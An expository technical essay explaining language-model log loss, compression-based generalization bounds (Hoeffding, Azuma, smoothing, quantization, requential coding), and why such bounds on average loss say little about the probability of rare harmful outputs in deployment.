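# What generalization bounds on language-model log loss imply about specific behaviors

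## Log loss, and harmful behavior as an event with a probability

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits a trained model's expected loss on new data, with a stated confidence, to its loss on the training data plus a penalty for the model's complexity. For a long time, these bounds were useless for large neural networks because they were higher than the loss from random guessing. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) proved the first bounds for pretrained language models that are lower than that. Their bounds apply to log loss, which measures how improbable the model made each next word of ordinary text, on average.

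Most people who worry about language models worry about harmful behavior, such as a model occasionally giving a user working instructions for making a poison. A guarantee about log loss helps very little with this, even though the same probabilities determine both the loss and the chance that the model gives those instructions. Explaining why requires exact definitions of log loss and harmful behavior.

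### From next-token probabilities to log loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a context, meaning the tokens so far, it puts a probability on every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. That is enough to give a probability to any text whatever, by multiplication. Write M for the model and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens:

M(x₁, …, x_T) = M(x₁) × M(x₂ | x₁) × … × M(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

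Generating text uses the same probabilities. The software draws a token at random from the model's distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats. So a language model defines a probability distribution over texts, and any reply it writes is one sample from that distribution.

To compute log loss, take a text that somebody actually wrote and look up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate": take minus the logarithm of each probability, then average. Say each word is one token and a model gives them these probabilities:

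| Token | Probability, given the words before it | Loss in bits | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/16 | 4 | 2.77 |
| really | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| like | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| chocolate | 1/32 | 5 | 3.47 |
| Average | | 4 | 2.77 |

Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The four probabilities multiply to 1/65,536, which is 2⁻¹⁶, and 16 bits over four tokens is 4 bits per token. Log loss is therefore the probability of the whole text, rewritten on a logarithmic scale and divided by length. Other names for it are cross-entropy and log-perplexity. (Perplexity itself is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, here 16, as if the model were choosing evenly among 16 tokens at each step.)

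*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the standard result that minus the log of an outcome's probability is also the number of bits needed to encode that outcome with a code built from the model's predictions. A good predictor of text is therefore a good compressor of text, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats "predictor" and "compressor" as interchangeable. A different quantity, the number of bits needed to write down the model itself, sets the penalty in the bounds.

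Log loss has no upper limit. If the model had given "chocolate" one chance in a million, the loss on that token would have been about 20 bits, and the average would have risen from 4 to 7.7. At probability zero the loss is infinite, which makes it harder to prove theorems about the average. More important for dangerous outputs, the loss on this sentence depends only on the probabilities the model gave the tokens that appear in it. The model put 31/32 of its probability on words other than "chocolate", and the loss is the same whether all of that went to "coffee" and "cats" or a small part went to something vile.

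A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11 nats per token. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, put the typical training loss of a language model at around 2. In November 2026 OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its models on a fixed set of held-out code from its own codebase. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss on this code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reads the values as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed later model. In nats per token, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to about 47%. OpenAI's figures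 are comparable only with each other, because code is more predictable than prose and the loss per token depends on how text is split into tokens.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants log loss to inform safety standards that AI companies share. In response, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss describes the raw model and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A model learns to be a helpful and harmless assistant in that later stage, to the extent that it does.

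### Entropy plus KL divergence

Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose half of all writers continue "I really like" with "chocolate" and the other half with "coffee". The best possible predictor gives each word probability 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit, which is the entropy of the text at this point. A model that gives "chocolate" 3/4 and "coffee" 1/4 has a loss of 0.42 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, or 1.21 bits on average. The extra 0.21 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the model's excess loss over the best possible predictor.

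The split holds in general. With P for the true distribution of the text:

log loss = entropy of P + KL divergence from P to M

*Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies this kind of model to particle physics, sets out the identity for whole sequences. The identity follows from writing −log M as −log P plus log(P/M) and averaging over text from P, which turns the two terms into the entropy and the KL divergence. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches P exactly.

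We can measure only the sum of entropy and divergence, by averaging a model's log loss over fresh text. Separating the two would require knowing P, the true probability of each continuation. We can't estimate P by counting continuations, because a context more than a few dozen words long has usually been written only once. A measured loss of 2 nats could be 1.9 nats of entropy and 0.1 of divergence, or 1.5 of entropy and 0.5 of divergence.

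Researchers estimate the entropy indirectly by fitting the curve E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the losses of many models, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They take E to be the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Finzi and colleagues call E the irreducible error and describe it as the entropy of natural text. But E is an extrapolated estimate of the lowest loss that one family of models could reach with one way of training. It equals the entropy only if that family can reach a perfect predictor.

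An argument from log loss to the probability of a particular output has to rely on the KL divergence, the part of the loss that measures how far the model's distribution lies from that of real text. The only certain bound on it is weak. Entropy is never negative, so the KL divergence is at most the whole measured loss.

### A behavior is a set of completions

In everyday speech a model either "will" or "won't" explain how to make a nerve agent. For a thing that samples its replies, the better question is how often. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a behavior by a yes-or-no test on outputs. The probability of the behavior for a given prompt is then the probability that a sampled output passes the test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the same with an automated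 judge of harm. Call the set of all completions that count as harmful the harmful event, A. For a prompt c,

M(A | c) = the sum of M(x | c) over every completion x in A

Each term in that sum is easy to compute. One run of the model over a completion gives the probability of each token, and the product of these is the probability of that exact completion. The sum itself is hard to compute because A contains too many completions to list.

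Any particular long string is extremely improbable, even if it is a good reply, so the low probability of one harmful string doesn't show that the harmful behavior is rare. Suppose a model gives each token of a harmful 100-token reply probability 1/2. The reply then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰. If 80 of the 100 positions each have an equally likely alternative that preserves the meaning, there are 2⁸⁰ versions of the reply, and their total probability is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A busy service would produce some version every day, even though no feasible amount of sampling would be likely to produce the original string.

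Jones and colleagues faced this trade-off when they studied requests for dangerous chemicals. They could compute the probability of one fixed harmful sentence in a single pass through the model, and for most of their experiments they relied on measures like this, which take little compute. They say that the fixed sentence may not reflect how likely the model is to produce useful instructions in some form. Repeated sampling comes closer to measuring that likelihood, but it takes far more compute.

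Sampling many times also changes which models look safe. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreak tricks. With one reply per request, always using the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The larger numbers call for caution because an automated judge decided what was harmful, and at these rates the results depend heavily on how harm is defined and on who or what applies the definition. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would get at least one "harmful" answer even if every reply were harmless.

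A claim about the probability that a model does X is incomplete unless it specifies the prompts. The probability of a behavior in use, q, is the average of M(A | c) over the prompts that people actually send. Suppose a model complies with a certain kind of dangerous request 1% of the time and never produces the material otherwise. If one prompt in 10,000 is such a request, q is one in a million. If the users are mostly attackers and one prompt in ten is such a request, q is one in a thousand for the same model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

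### The arithmetic of repeated use

With probability q per response, n responses contain qn harmful ones on average. If the responses are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Jones and colleagues give each prompt its own probability pᵢ, so the probability of at least one occurrence is one minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). When the prompts are independent draws from one population, averaging over the draw gives back the simple formula, 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the population average. Unlike the expected count qn, this formula requires independence, and real prompts are not quite independent because a user who gets a refusal will often try again with nearly the same words.

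If q is one in a million and n is a hundred million responses a day, the expected number of harmful responses is 100 a day, or 36,500 a year. The chance of a day with none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

Angell and colleagues consider a smaller case, a million queries a day at the same rate, and approximate the probability of at least one harmful output as qn, which is 1. That approximation is accurate only when qn is well below 1. Here the expected number of harmful outputs is 1 per day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, so more than a third of days would have none.

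A hundred million responses a day is a modest figure. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. About a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by then, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. A year later OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion responses a day, a behavior that occurs in one response in a million would occur 2,500 times a day.

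For a 99% chance that a day of a hundred million responses includes no harmful ones, q has to be about one in ten billion. For the same chance over a whole year, it has to be below one in three trillion. A useful guarantee would have to reach these magnitudes for a behavior where one instance could be a catastrophe, though not for a lesser harm such as a rude reply.

### What a high-probability guarantee looks like

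The theorems about log loss are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) statements. Under such a theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's expected loss on a new draw from the population is at most B. "Probably" refers to the δ, and "approximately" refers to the gap between B and the best achievable loss. Interpreting a PAC statement requires knowing its confidence level, the population and the loss being averaged.

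Finzi and colleagues evaluate their bounds at δ = 0.01. This means that if someone repeatedly drew a fresh training set, trained a model and computed the bound, the bound would be false at most one time in a hundred. It does not mean that 99% of the model's replies are fine. Raising the confidence barely loosens the bound, because going from δ = 0.01 to one in a million adds only about 9 nats to a term that already contains the compressed size of the model. For a model with a billion parameters stored at 3 bits each, that size is around two billion nats.

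The main bound of Lotfi and colleagues applies to documents drawn independently from the same source as the training corpus. It limits the mean, across all such documents, of each document's log loss per token. High loss on rare documents barely changes this mean. If one document in a million has a loss 10 nats per token higher than it should, the mean rises by 0.00001 nats per token.

The form of a generalization bound allows a guarantee on harm. If the loss is 1 when a response falls in the harmful event and 0 when it doesn't, and the population is users' prompts, then the expected loss is exactly q, the probability of a harmful response. The compression bounds for language models instead use log loss as the loss and documents from a corpus as the population.

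## How compressing a model gives a bound on its average log loss

A model's loss on its training text underestimates its loss on new text, because training adjusted the model to fit the training text. The bounds limit how large this underestimate can be. The size of the compressed model measures how much information the model can store, which limits how closely it can fit chance patterns in its training text. The basic proof uses two textbook inequalities and a way of counting models.

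### From one fixed model to a trained one

Suppose that somebody fixes a model M before seeing any data, then draws m documents independently from some source and measures the model's loss on each. Let R̂ be the average of these losses and R the expected loss on a new document. If every possible loss lies in an interval of width Δ, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that R̂ is too low by t or more:

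Pr(R ≥ R̂ + t) ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

With 10,000 documents and a range of 19 bits, the chance of an error above 0.24 bits is less than 5%.

This doesn't apply directly to a trained model, because training used the data to choose it. If a thousand people each toss a fair coin ten times, more likely than not somebody will get ten heads, and it would be a mistake to infer that their coin is biased. Training likewise searches an enormous number of models for one with a low R̂, and some of them will have a low R̂ by luck.

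Lotfi and colleagues handle the search with a union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. They split δ, the total failure probability, among all the models that training could produce. Each model M gets a share w(M)δ, and the weights w(M) add up to at most 1. Setting the right side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to w(M)δ and solving for t gives each model its own margin:

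t(M) = Δ √[(ln 1/w(M) + ln 1/δ) / 2m]

The chance that even one model exceeds its margin is then at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, R ≤ R̂ + t(M) holds for every model at once, including the trained one, no matter how it was selected.

The weights form a prior. Any prior gives a valid bound if it is chosen before the data is seen, but a model with a tiny weight gets a margin too wide to be useful. This proof uses a prior that favors short descriptions, with w(M) = 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits in the model's compressed file. These weights add up to at most 1 as long as no valid file is the beginning of another. Adding a few bits that state the file's length ensures this, and a file of 14 billion bits needs fewer than 70 of them.

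Since ln 1/w(M) is now L ln 2, which is the compressed size in nats, the bound becomes

R ≤ R̂ + Δ √[(L ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2m]

The file can contain anything from which a fixed program can rebuild the model, so it doesn't have to list the weights. The architecture and the random starting weights don't add to the file's size because they don't depend on the data. Each setting that somebody tunes after looking at the data adds bits, such as 3 bits for picking one of eight values. Because the penalty contains a square root, halving it takes a file a quarter of the size or four times as many samples.

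### Why the range has to be finite

The penalty is proportional to Δ, and log loss has no upper limit. This is a problem because no sample can rule out rare documents with arbitrarily large losses. If one document in a billion had a loss of ten billion bits per token, it would add 10 bits per token to the expected loss, but a sample of a million documents would almost certainly miss it.

Lotfi and colleagues solve this with prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's next-token distribution with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

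smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss on any token is at most log₂(V/α). The possible losses lie in an interval of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

A larger α lowers the maximum loss but can raise the loss on a token by more. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. With α = 0.1, no token has a loss above about 19 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. With α = 0.0001, this increase is negligible, but the maximum loss rises to about 29 bits, which increases the penalty. Lotfi and colleagues try eight values for each model and keep the best. The bound then holds for the smoothed model, and smoothing affects the text a model generates more than its loss.

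### Documents as samples

The proof requires independent samples. Tokens within a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one sample, which leaves far fewer samples. Their training corpus, OpenWebText, has about nine billion tokens, or about nine million documents if a document averages a thousand tokens.

By a rough calculation, with a range of 19 bits and nine million samples, keeping the penalty to 2 bits requires a compressed file of at most about 290,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. When Lotfi and colleagues trained it in the usual way and compressed it afterwards, the bound was 70.76 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing.

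SubLoRA makes the file small enough by changing how the model is trained. The model starts from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a seed. Training adjusts only a short list of numbers, typically tens of thousands, and a fixed random projection turns these into low-rank changes to some of the weight matrices. SubLoRA rounds each number to one of 11 or 17 levels and compresses the list, which makes up nearly all of the file.

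This gave a bound of 12.12 bits per token. The bound was looser with only the low-rank changes (13.09 bits) or only the projection (14.59 bits). Most of the 12.12 bits reflects the compressed model's high loss, which was 10.53 bits on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally. The bound was therefore fairly tight for the compressed model, but that model was poor and often wrote ungrammatical text.

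Four larger versions, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models find simpler descriptions of the same data. The differences are small. However, the team tuned the larger versions less thoroughly, so better bounds may exist.

Computing R̂ over all the training text would have taken three days on eight GPUs. Estimating it from 10,000 randomly chosen documents took 45 minutes on one GPU, but added a second Hoeffding term to the bound for the sampling error. With a loss range of 19 bits, that term is about 0.23 bits.

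### Tokens as samples

Counting tokens instead of documents as data points improves the bound, because there are about a thousand times as many tokens. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this without assuming that tokens are independent.

For each position in the training text, take the expected loss on the next token given its context, and subtract the loss on the token that actually came next. The difference may be positive or negative, and its size can depend on everything before it. But given the past, its average is zero. A running total of such differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality limits how far the total can drift, and it has the same form as Hoeffding's:

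Pr(average difference > t) ≤ exp(−2mt²/Δ²)

Here m is the number of tokens, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. But the bound now applies to the expected loss when the next token after each context in the training text is resampled from the true data distribution given that context, so it does not cover new contexts.

This version also lets α vary from token to token. A small added layer applies more smoothing where the model's prediction is risky and less where it is safe. Δ then becomes the root mean square of the per-token ranges.

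With nine billion samples, the 2-bit penalty allows a file of about 290 million bits, or 2.3 bits per parameter of the smallest GPT-2, which ordinary compression can achieve. Lotfi and colleagues rounded the weights of OpenAI's released GPT-2 models to a few levels (quantization) and got bounds of 7.61 bits per token for 124 million parameters, 8.50 for 355 million and 10.47 for 774 million. The 124-million-parameter model writes coherent text. SubLoRA, the only method that worked well with documents, gave a worse bound here, 10.49, because its training loss was high. Milder compression during training, with structured "Monarch" matrices, gave 7.65.

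They also computed bounds for Meta's LLaMA2 models, which other researchers had already quantized to 2 bits per weight, measuring the loss on Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds were 4.28 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion. Uniform guessing over LLaMA2's vocabulary would give a loss of 14.97 bits.

The penalty for the 7B model is easy to reconstruct. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each make a file of 14 billion bits, or 9.7 billion nats. Dividing this by twice the number of tokens gives 0.0040, whose square root is 0.064. Multiplying by a range of 19 bits, which corresponds to an α of about 6%, gives a penalty of 1.2 bits. Lotfi and colleagues again measured the loss on a sample of 10,000, this time of tokens, which adds about 0.23 bits to the bound. The remaining 2.8 bits or so is the measured loss of the smoothed, quantized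 model.

The same arithmetic works for the larger models:

| Model, at 2 bits per weight | File size, billions of bits | Penalty, reconstructed (bits) | Published bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 14 | 1.2 | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 26 | 1.6 | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 140 | 3.8 | 6.39 (or 6.14) |

The 70B model predicts text better than the 7B model, but its bound is looser. Its file is ten times as large and the number of tokens is the same, so the penalty is √10, or 3.2, times as large, which adds 2.6 bits. The 7B model's entire measured loss is about 2.8 bits, so no realistic improvement in prediction could offset that. The penalty grows this much because size is measured as 2 bits for each weight, whatever the weight contributes. The looser bound is therefore not evidence that the larger model generalizes worse.

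The figure of 6.39 for the 70B model in the paper's main results is probably a mistake. The full results give 6.14 for this model and 6.40 for the version Meta tuned for chat, and the error rates printed next to 6.39 belong to the chat version. The correct value for the base model is therefore most likely 6.14, which is still looser than the bounds for the smaller models.

Using more bits per weight lowers the measured loss but raises the penalty. For the 7B model, the penalty rises by more than the loss falls, so the bound loosens from 4.28 at 2 bits per weight to 4.35 at 3 bits and 4.49 at 4 bits. The 70B model's bound loosens from 6.14 to 6.77 and 7.33 over the same settings. The chat versions' bounds (4.54 for 7B and 4.77 for 13B) are looser than the base models' because tuning a model for dialogue makes it worse at predicting ordinary text.

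The theorem holds for any loss with a finite range. Lotfi and colleagues also apply it to a loss that is 1 when the model's most probable token is wrong and 0 when it is right. The average of this loss is the model's error rate, which they bound at 47.5% for LLaMA2-7B. For models of antibody sequences, which have a vocabulary of 29 tokens, they report log-loss bounds of 1.62 to 2.41 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for guessing uniformly.

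### Using the spread of the loss instead of its range

Azuma's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the loss on each token could vary across the whole 19-bit range. Actual losses vary much less. Freedman's inequality, another result about martingales, uses the variance instead of the range and gives a tighter bound when the variance is small. Its original form requires the true variance, which depends on the unknown distribution of text.

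Finzi and colleagues proved a version that needs only measurable quantities. At each position, they compare the actual loss with the average loss over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. The typical size of this difference, Σ, takes the place of the true spread. If C is the compressed size in nats divided by the number of training tokens (plus a negligible term for the confidence level), their penalty has four parts. They illustrate it with a vocabulary of 50,000, weights of 3 bits each and 20 training tokens per parameter, so that C is about 1/9:

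| Term | Where it comes from | Value in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Size of the model, times the loss of uniform guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Spread of the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Quantization gap | Loss added by rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | about 1.8 |

Added to a training loss of about 2 nats, this makes a guarantee of about 3.8 nats, against 11 for guessing.

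The main gain is in the first term, where the largest factor multiplies C, whereas the penalty from Azuma's inequality is proportional to √C. With C = 1/9 and a range of only 11 nats, Azuma's penalty would be 2.6 nats, compared with 1.22 nats here. The advantage grows as C shrinks. For LLaMA2-7B on the Amber corpus, C is about 0.008. The first three terms then add up to roughly 0.35 bits if Σ is 0.3, while Azuma's penalty is 1.2 bits.

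Finzi and colleagues also used calculus instead of trial to choose α. The best value is close to C/(1 + C), or 10% in the example. The term √(2C) rounds up the amount this smoothing adds to the bound, which is exactly 0.36 nats in the example. They consider the term pessimistic and expect that a better treatment of unlimited losses could remove it.

They tested the theorem on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. For each size they used a checkpoint with about 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They quantized the weights to 4 bits and dropped the largest model because it did not quantize properly. Across the remaining models, the bound improved steadily with size. The quantization gap fell, and the measured Σ fell toward about 0.27. That is higher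 than the 0.1 in their example, but using it there would add only 0.06 nats. The two largest terms, C ln V and the smoothing term, stayed constant because the number of parameters per token and the number of bits per parameter were fixed.

So their larger models have tighter bounds mainly because they fit the training text better. To show that the penalty itself vanishes with scale, someone would have to prove that the compressed size grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Finzi and colleagues estimated from training curves that it grows roughly as the square root of the parameter count. But their estimate is the difference between two code lengths, not the length of an actual file.

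### Shorter files in 2026

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) supplied a rigorous version and gives the tightest of these bounds. It describes a model by how the model learned. A "student" model starts from weights that anyone can regenerate from a seed. At each step, it generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text, using reproducible random numbers. A "teacher", usually a model of the same design that trains on real text, selects one candidate in such a way that the selected batches follow the teacher's own distribution. The student trains on the selected batch, and a file records only the batch's number. Anyone with the file can replay the training and get the same student without the teacher.

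Recording a choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's. The two distributions stay close throughout training, so each choice takes few bits. In tests with 100-million-parameter models, recording the choices took ten to a hundred times fewer bits per token than encoding the real training text.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the compressed file takes up around 1 bit per parameter, and this ratio falls as models grow. By the formula of Finzi and colleagues, with GPT-2's vocabulary and Σ at 0.3, the penalty is about 0.7 nats at 1 bit per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, it would be about 2.1 nats even if quantization did not make the model's predictions worse.

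The new code also reverses the pattern in the LLaMA2 results. When Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same two billion tokens, the larger models had tighter bounds. A larger model needed a shorter file to reach any given loss, because it learned more from each token and so needed fewer choices from the teacher.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, so a developer with an existing model would have to distill it into a student first to get a guarantee. Producing the file is impractical because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the KL divergence, but this doesn't weaken the bound, which requires only that a file of the stated length exists.

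Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, measure the complexity of a model's internal activations instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates these activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Their union bound runs over the sets of features the model might use. The bounds are 14.84 bits per token for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing, and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97.

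These numbers are weaker than they look. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal froze both models before measuring the loss on 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens. Hoeffding's inequality alone can bound a frozen model's average loss from fresh data, without a union bound. Its margin here would be about 0.08 bits, compared with a complexity penalty of about 7 bits for GPT-2. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the Hoeffding bound would be tighter, but defend theirs as an explanation of why the model generalizes.

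Most of the 7 bits comes from overestimating the information needed to specify which dictionary features GPT-2 used. GPT-2 used 24,399 of the 24,576 features, and specifying the 177 it did not use takes about 1,050 nats, but the paper's formula gives about 24,600. Using 1,050 nats instead would reduce the penalty to about 1.4 bits.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) leave the model unchanged. They bound the loss of a simpler surrogate and add a term for how often the surrogate and the model disagree on fresh data. However, they tested language models on classifying Amazon reviews, not on next-token prediction.

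### What the bounds were built to explain

These researchers wanted to explain why large models work on new text, not to certify that a model is safe. A network with billions of parameters is flexible enough to fit random labels, so older theories, which were based on everything a network could fit, predicted that it might memorize its training data and learn nothing else. Lotfi and colleagues open by asking whether language models generalize or parrot their training text.

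A compression bound limits how much of a model's average performance can come from memorization. The compressed LLaMA2-7B takes up 14 billion bits, or about 0.012 bits for each of the corpus's 1.2 trillion tokens. Its loss is about 12 bits per token lower than that of guessing. A file that small can't be a lookup table for the corpus, so nearly all of the average improvement has to come from regularities that hold across the text.

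The regularities also go beyond word frequencies. In the token-level paper, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short sequences. The best chain used one previous token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. The bound rose to 15.3 bits with two previous tokens and 22.4 with four, because the tables of counts became too large. GPT-2's bound fell with more context, from 11.1 bits with one previous token to 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024.

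In a separate experiment in that paper, Lotfi and colleagues studied memorization by training GPT-2 on number sequences that followed simple rules and, separately, on random ones. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy on the random sequences collapsed much sooner. Memorized data takes up more of the file than data the model can predict from a rule.

The requential code also gets longer as a model memorizes its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the file grew and the penalty rose faster than the loss fell. The bound was tightest after about one pass through the data.

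We can conclude much less from these results about any particular passage. At 3 bits per token, 14 billion bits could store more than four billion tokens word for word if the file held nothing else. That would be less than half a percent of the corpus, and a model could reproduce a great many documents exactly without contradicting its bound.

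## Which model and which text the bound covers

The published bound of 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B comes from token-level theorems, which limit the average loss of a rounded and smoothed copy of the model on next tokens redrawn after the contexts of one particular corpus. It does not limit the original model's loss on text in general. A chatbot user talks to a different model, in different contexts, and reads text that the model wrote itself.

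### A smoothed model as a writer

Finzi and colleagues use a smoothing weight of about C/(1 + C), which is 10% in their worked example. This much smoothing barely hurts the model's predictions, but in text sampled from the smoothed model, about one token in ten would be drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. A 500-token answer would contain about 50 random tokens, and the model would have to treat each of them as part of the text it was continuing.

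A smaller C allows lighter smoothing. The same formula gives these figures for three cases:

| Case | C | Smoothing weight | Random tokens in a 500-token answer | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 3 bits per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.11 | 10% | 50 | 1 in 10²³ |
| Requential code, 1 bit per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.035 | 3.3% | 17 | 1 in 25 million |
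| LLaMA2-7B at 2 bits per weight, Amber corpus | 0.008 | 0.8% | 4 | 1 in 50 |

In the worked example, smoothing gives every token a probability of at least one in 500,000. If the harmful event is a single forbidden token, such as a slur, the smoothed model would produce it by chance in about one in a thousand 500-token answers. Smoothing has the opposite effect on long harmful outputs. A 100-token recipe would come out free of random tokens about once in 38,000 attempts, so the smoothed model might look safe only because it garbles everything.

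It is mostly right to say that smoothing is a proof device and that nobody plans to deploy a smoothed model. Finzi and colleagues treat it that way, measuring the loss without smoothing and accounting for smoothing only in the penalty. Their proof works for any α fixed in advance, and 0.1 is the value that gives the tightest bound. With α = 1/50,000, only 1% of 500-token answers would contain a random token, and the guarantee in the worked example would loosen from about 3.8 nats to about 4.5. With α = 10⁻⁸, a given forbidden token would appear by chance in about one answer in ten billion, and the guarantee would be about 5.4 nats, compared with 11 for uniform guessing.

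Light smoothing also makes it possible to carry a limit on behavior back to the unsmoothed model. The smoothed model gives each token at least (1 − α) times its original probability. For any event A made up of completions of at most T tokens, this means

M(A | c) ≤ M_smoothed(A | c) / (1 − α)^T

With T = 500 and α = 1/50,000, the factor is 1.01. With α = 0.1, it is about 10²³, and the inequality is useless. So if someone had a good upper bound on the probability of a harmful event under a lightly smoothed model, it would also give a good bound for the unsmoothed model.

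The bound on log loss does not carry over to the unsmoothed model, because log loss has no upper limit without smoothing. Measures that depend only on how the model ranks tokens avoid this problem, because smoothing mixes in a uniform distribution, which does not change the ranking. The 47.5% limit on LLaMA2-7B's error rate therefore holds without smoothing, and software that always picks the most probable token would produce the same text with or without it.

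### Rounding the weights, and bounds that transfer

Quantization has no counterpart to the factor (1 − α)^T. Rounding the weights can raise or lower the probability of a particular output by any factor, and the "quantization gap" in the bound is only an average difference in loss on ordinary text. An operator can avoid this problem by running the quantized model itself. The 2-bit LLaMA2 models that Lotfi and colleagues tested were already public, and people run such models to save memory.

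The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues keeps the original weights and places no conditions on the original model's architecture or training. They measure how much the surrogate and original disagree on data that neither model trained on. If the surrogate does train on this data, they apply a larger penalty.

How much of the compressed surrogate's guarantee applies to the original model depends on the loss. For classification error, unlabeled examples are enough to transfer the bound, since one only has to count how often the two models choose different labels. An image classifier with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR10 got a bound of 35.06% this way. For GPT-2 classifying Amazon reviews, the team used the Huber loss, which needs no smoothing because it cannot exceed 0.18 in their setup. The model's test loss was 0.010 and its bound was 0.152, not far below that maximum.

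Log loss is harder because it changes so steeply near probability zero that the version for unlabeled data gives vacuous bounds. Bazinet and colleagues therefore use labeled data and a smoothed or clamped loss, which removes the rounding but not the smoothing. In next-token prediction, the text supplies the labels, because each label is the next token. But anyone with held-out text could also bound the original model's smoothed loss without a surrogate, by measuring it on that text and adding a small Hoeffding margin. The paper's own tightest bounds came from an ordinary held-out test, in which surrogates were trained on a random part of the data and certified on the rest.

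The method can also compare a model with its own quantized copy. For GPT-2 on the Amazon reviews, Bazinet and colleagues guaranteed that a 4-bit copy made with the right training disagrees with the original on at most about 2% of reviews. That is reassuring for sorting reviews, but too loose to show whether the two models differ on a behavior that matters at a rate of one in a million. The authors suggest their approach might extend to text generation through the token-level bound, but they have not done this.

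### Old contexts, new next tokens

The token-level theorem limits this average over the m positions in the corpus:

(1/m) × the sum over i of E[ −log M(Xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Only the capital Xᵢ is random, while the lowercase x's are text already written. If the corpus contains "I really like chocolate", the theorem covers the possibility that the next word after "I really like" had been "coffee". It does not cover what the model would predict after "I really like coffee", unless that text is also in the corpus. Lotfi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not extend to "data with contexts that are different".

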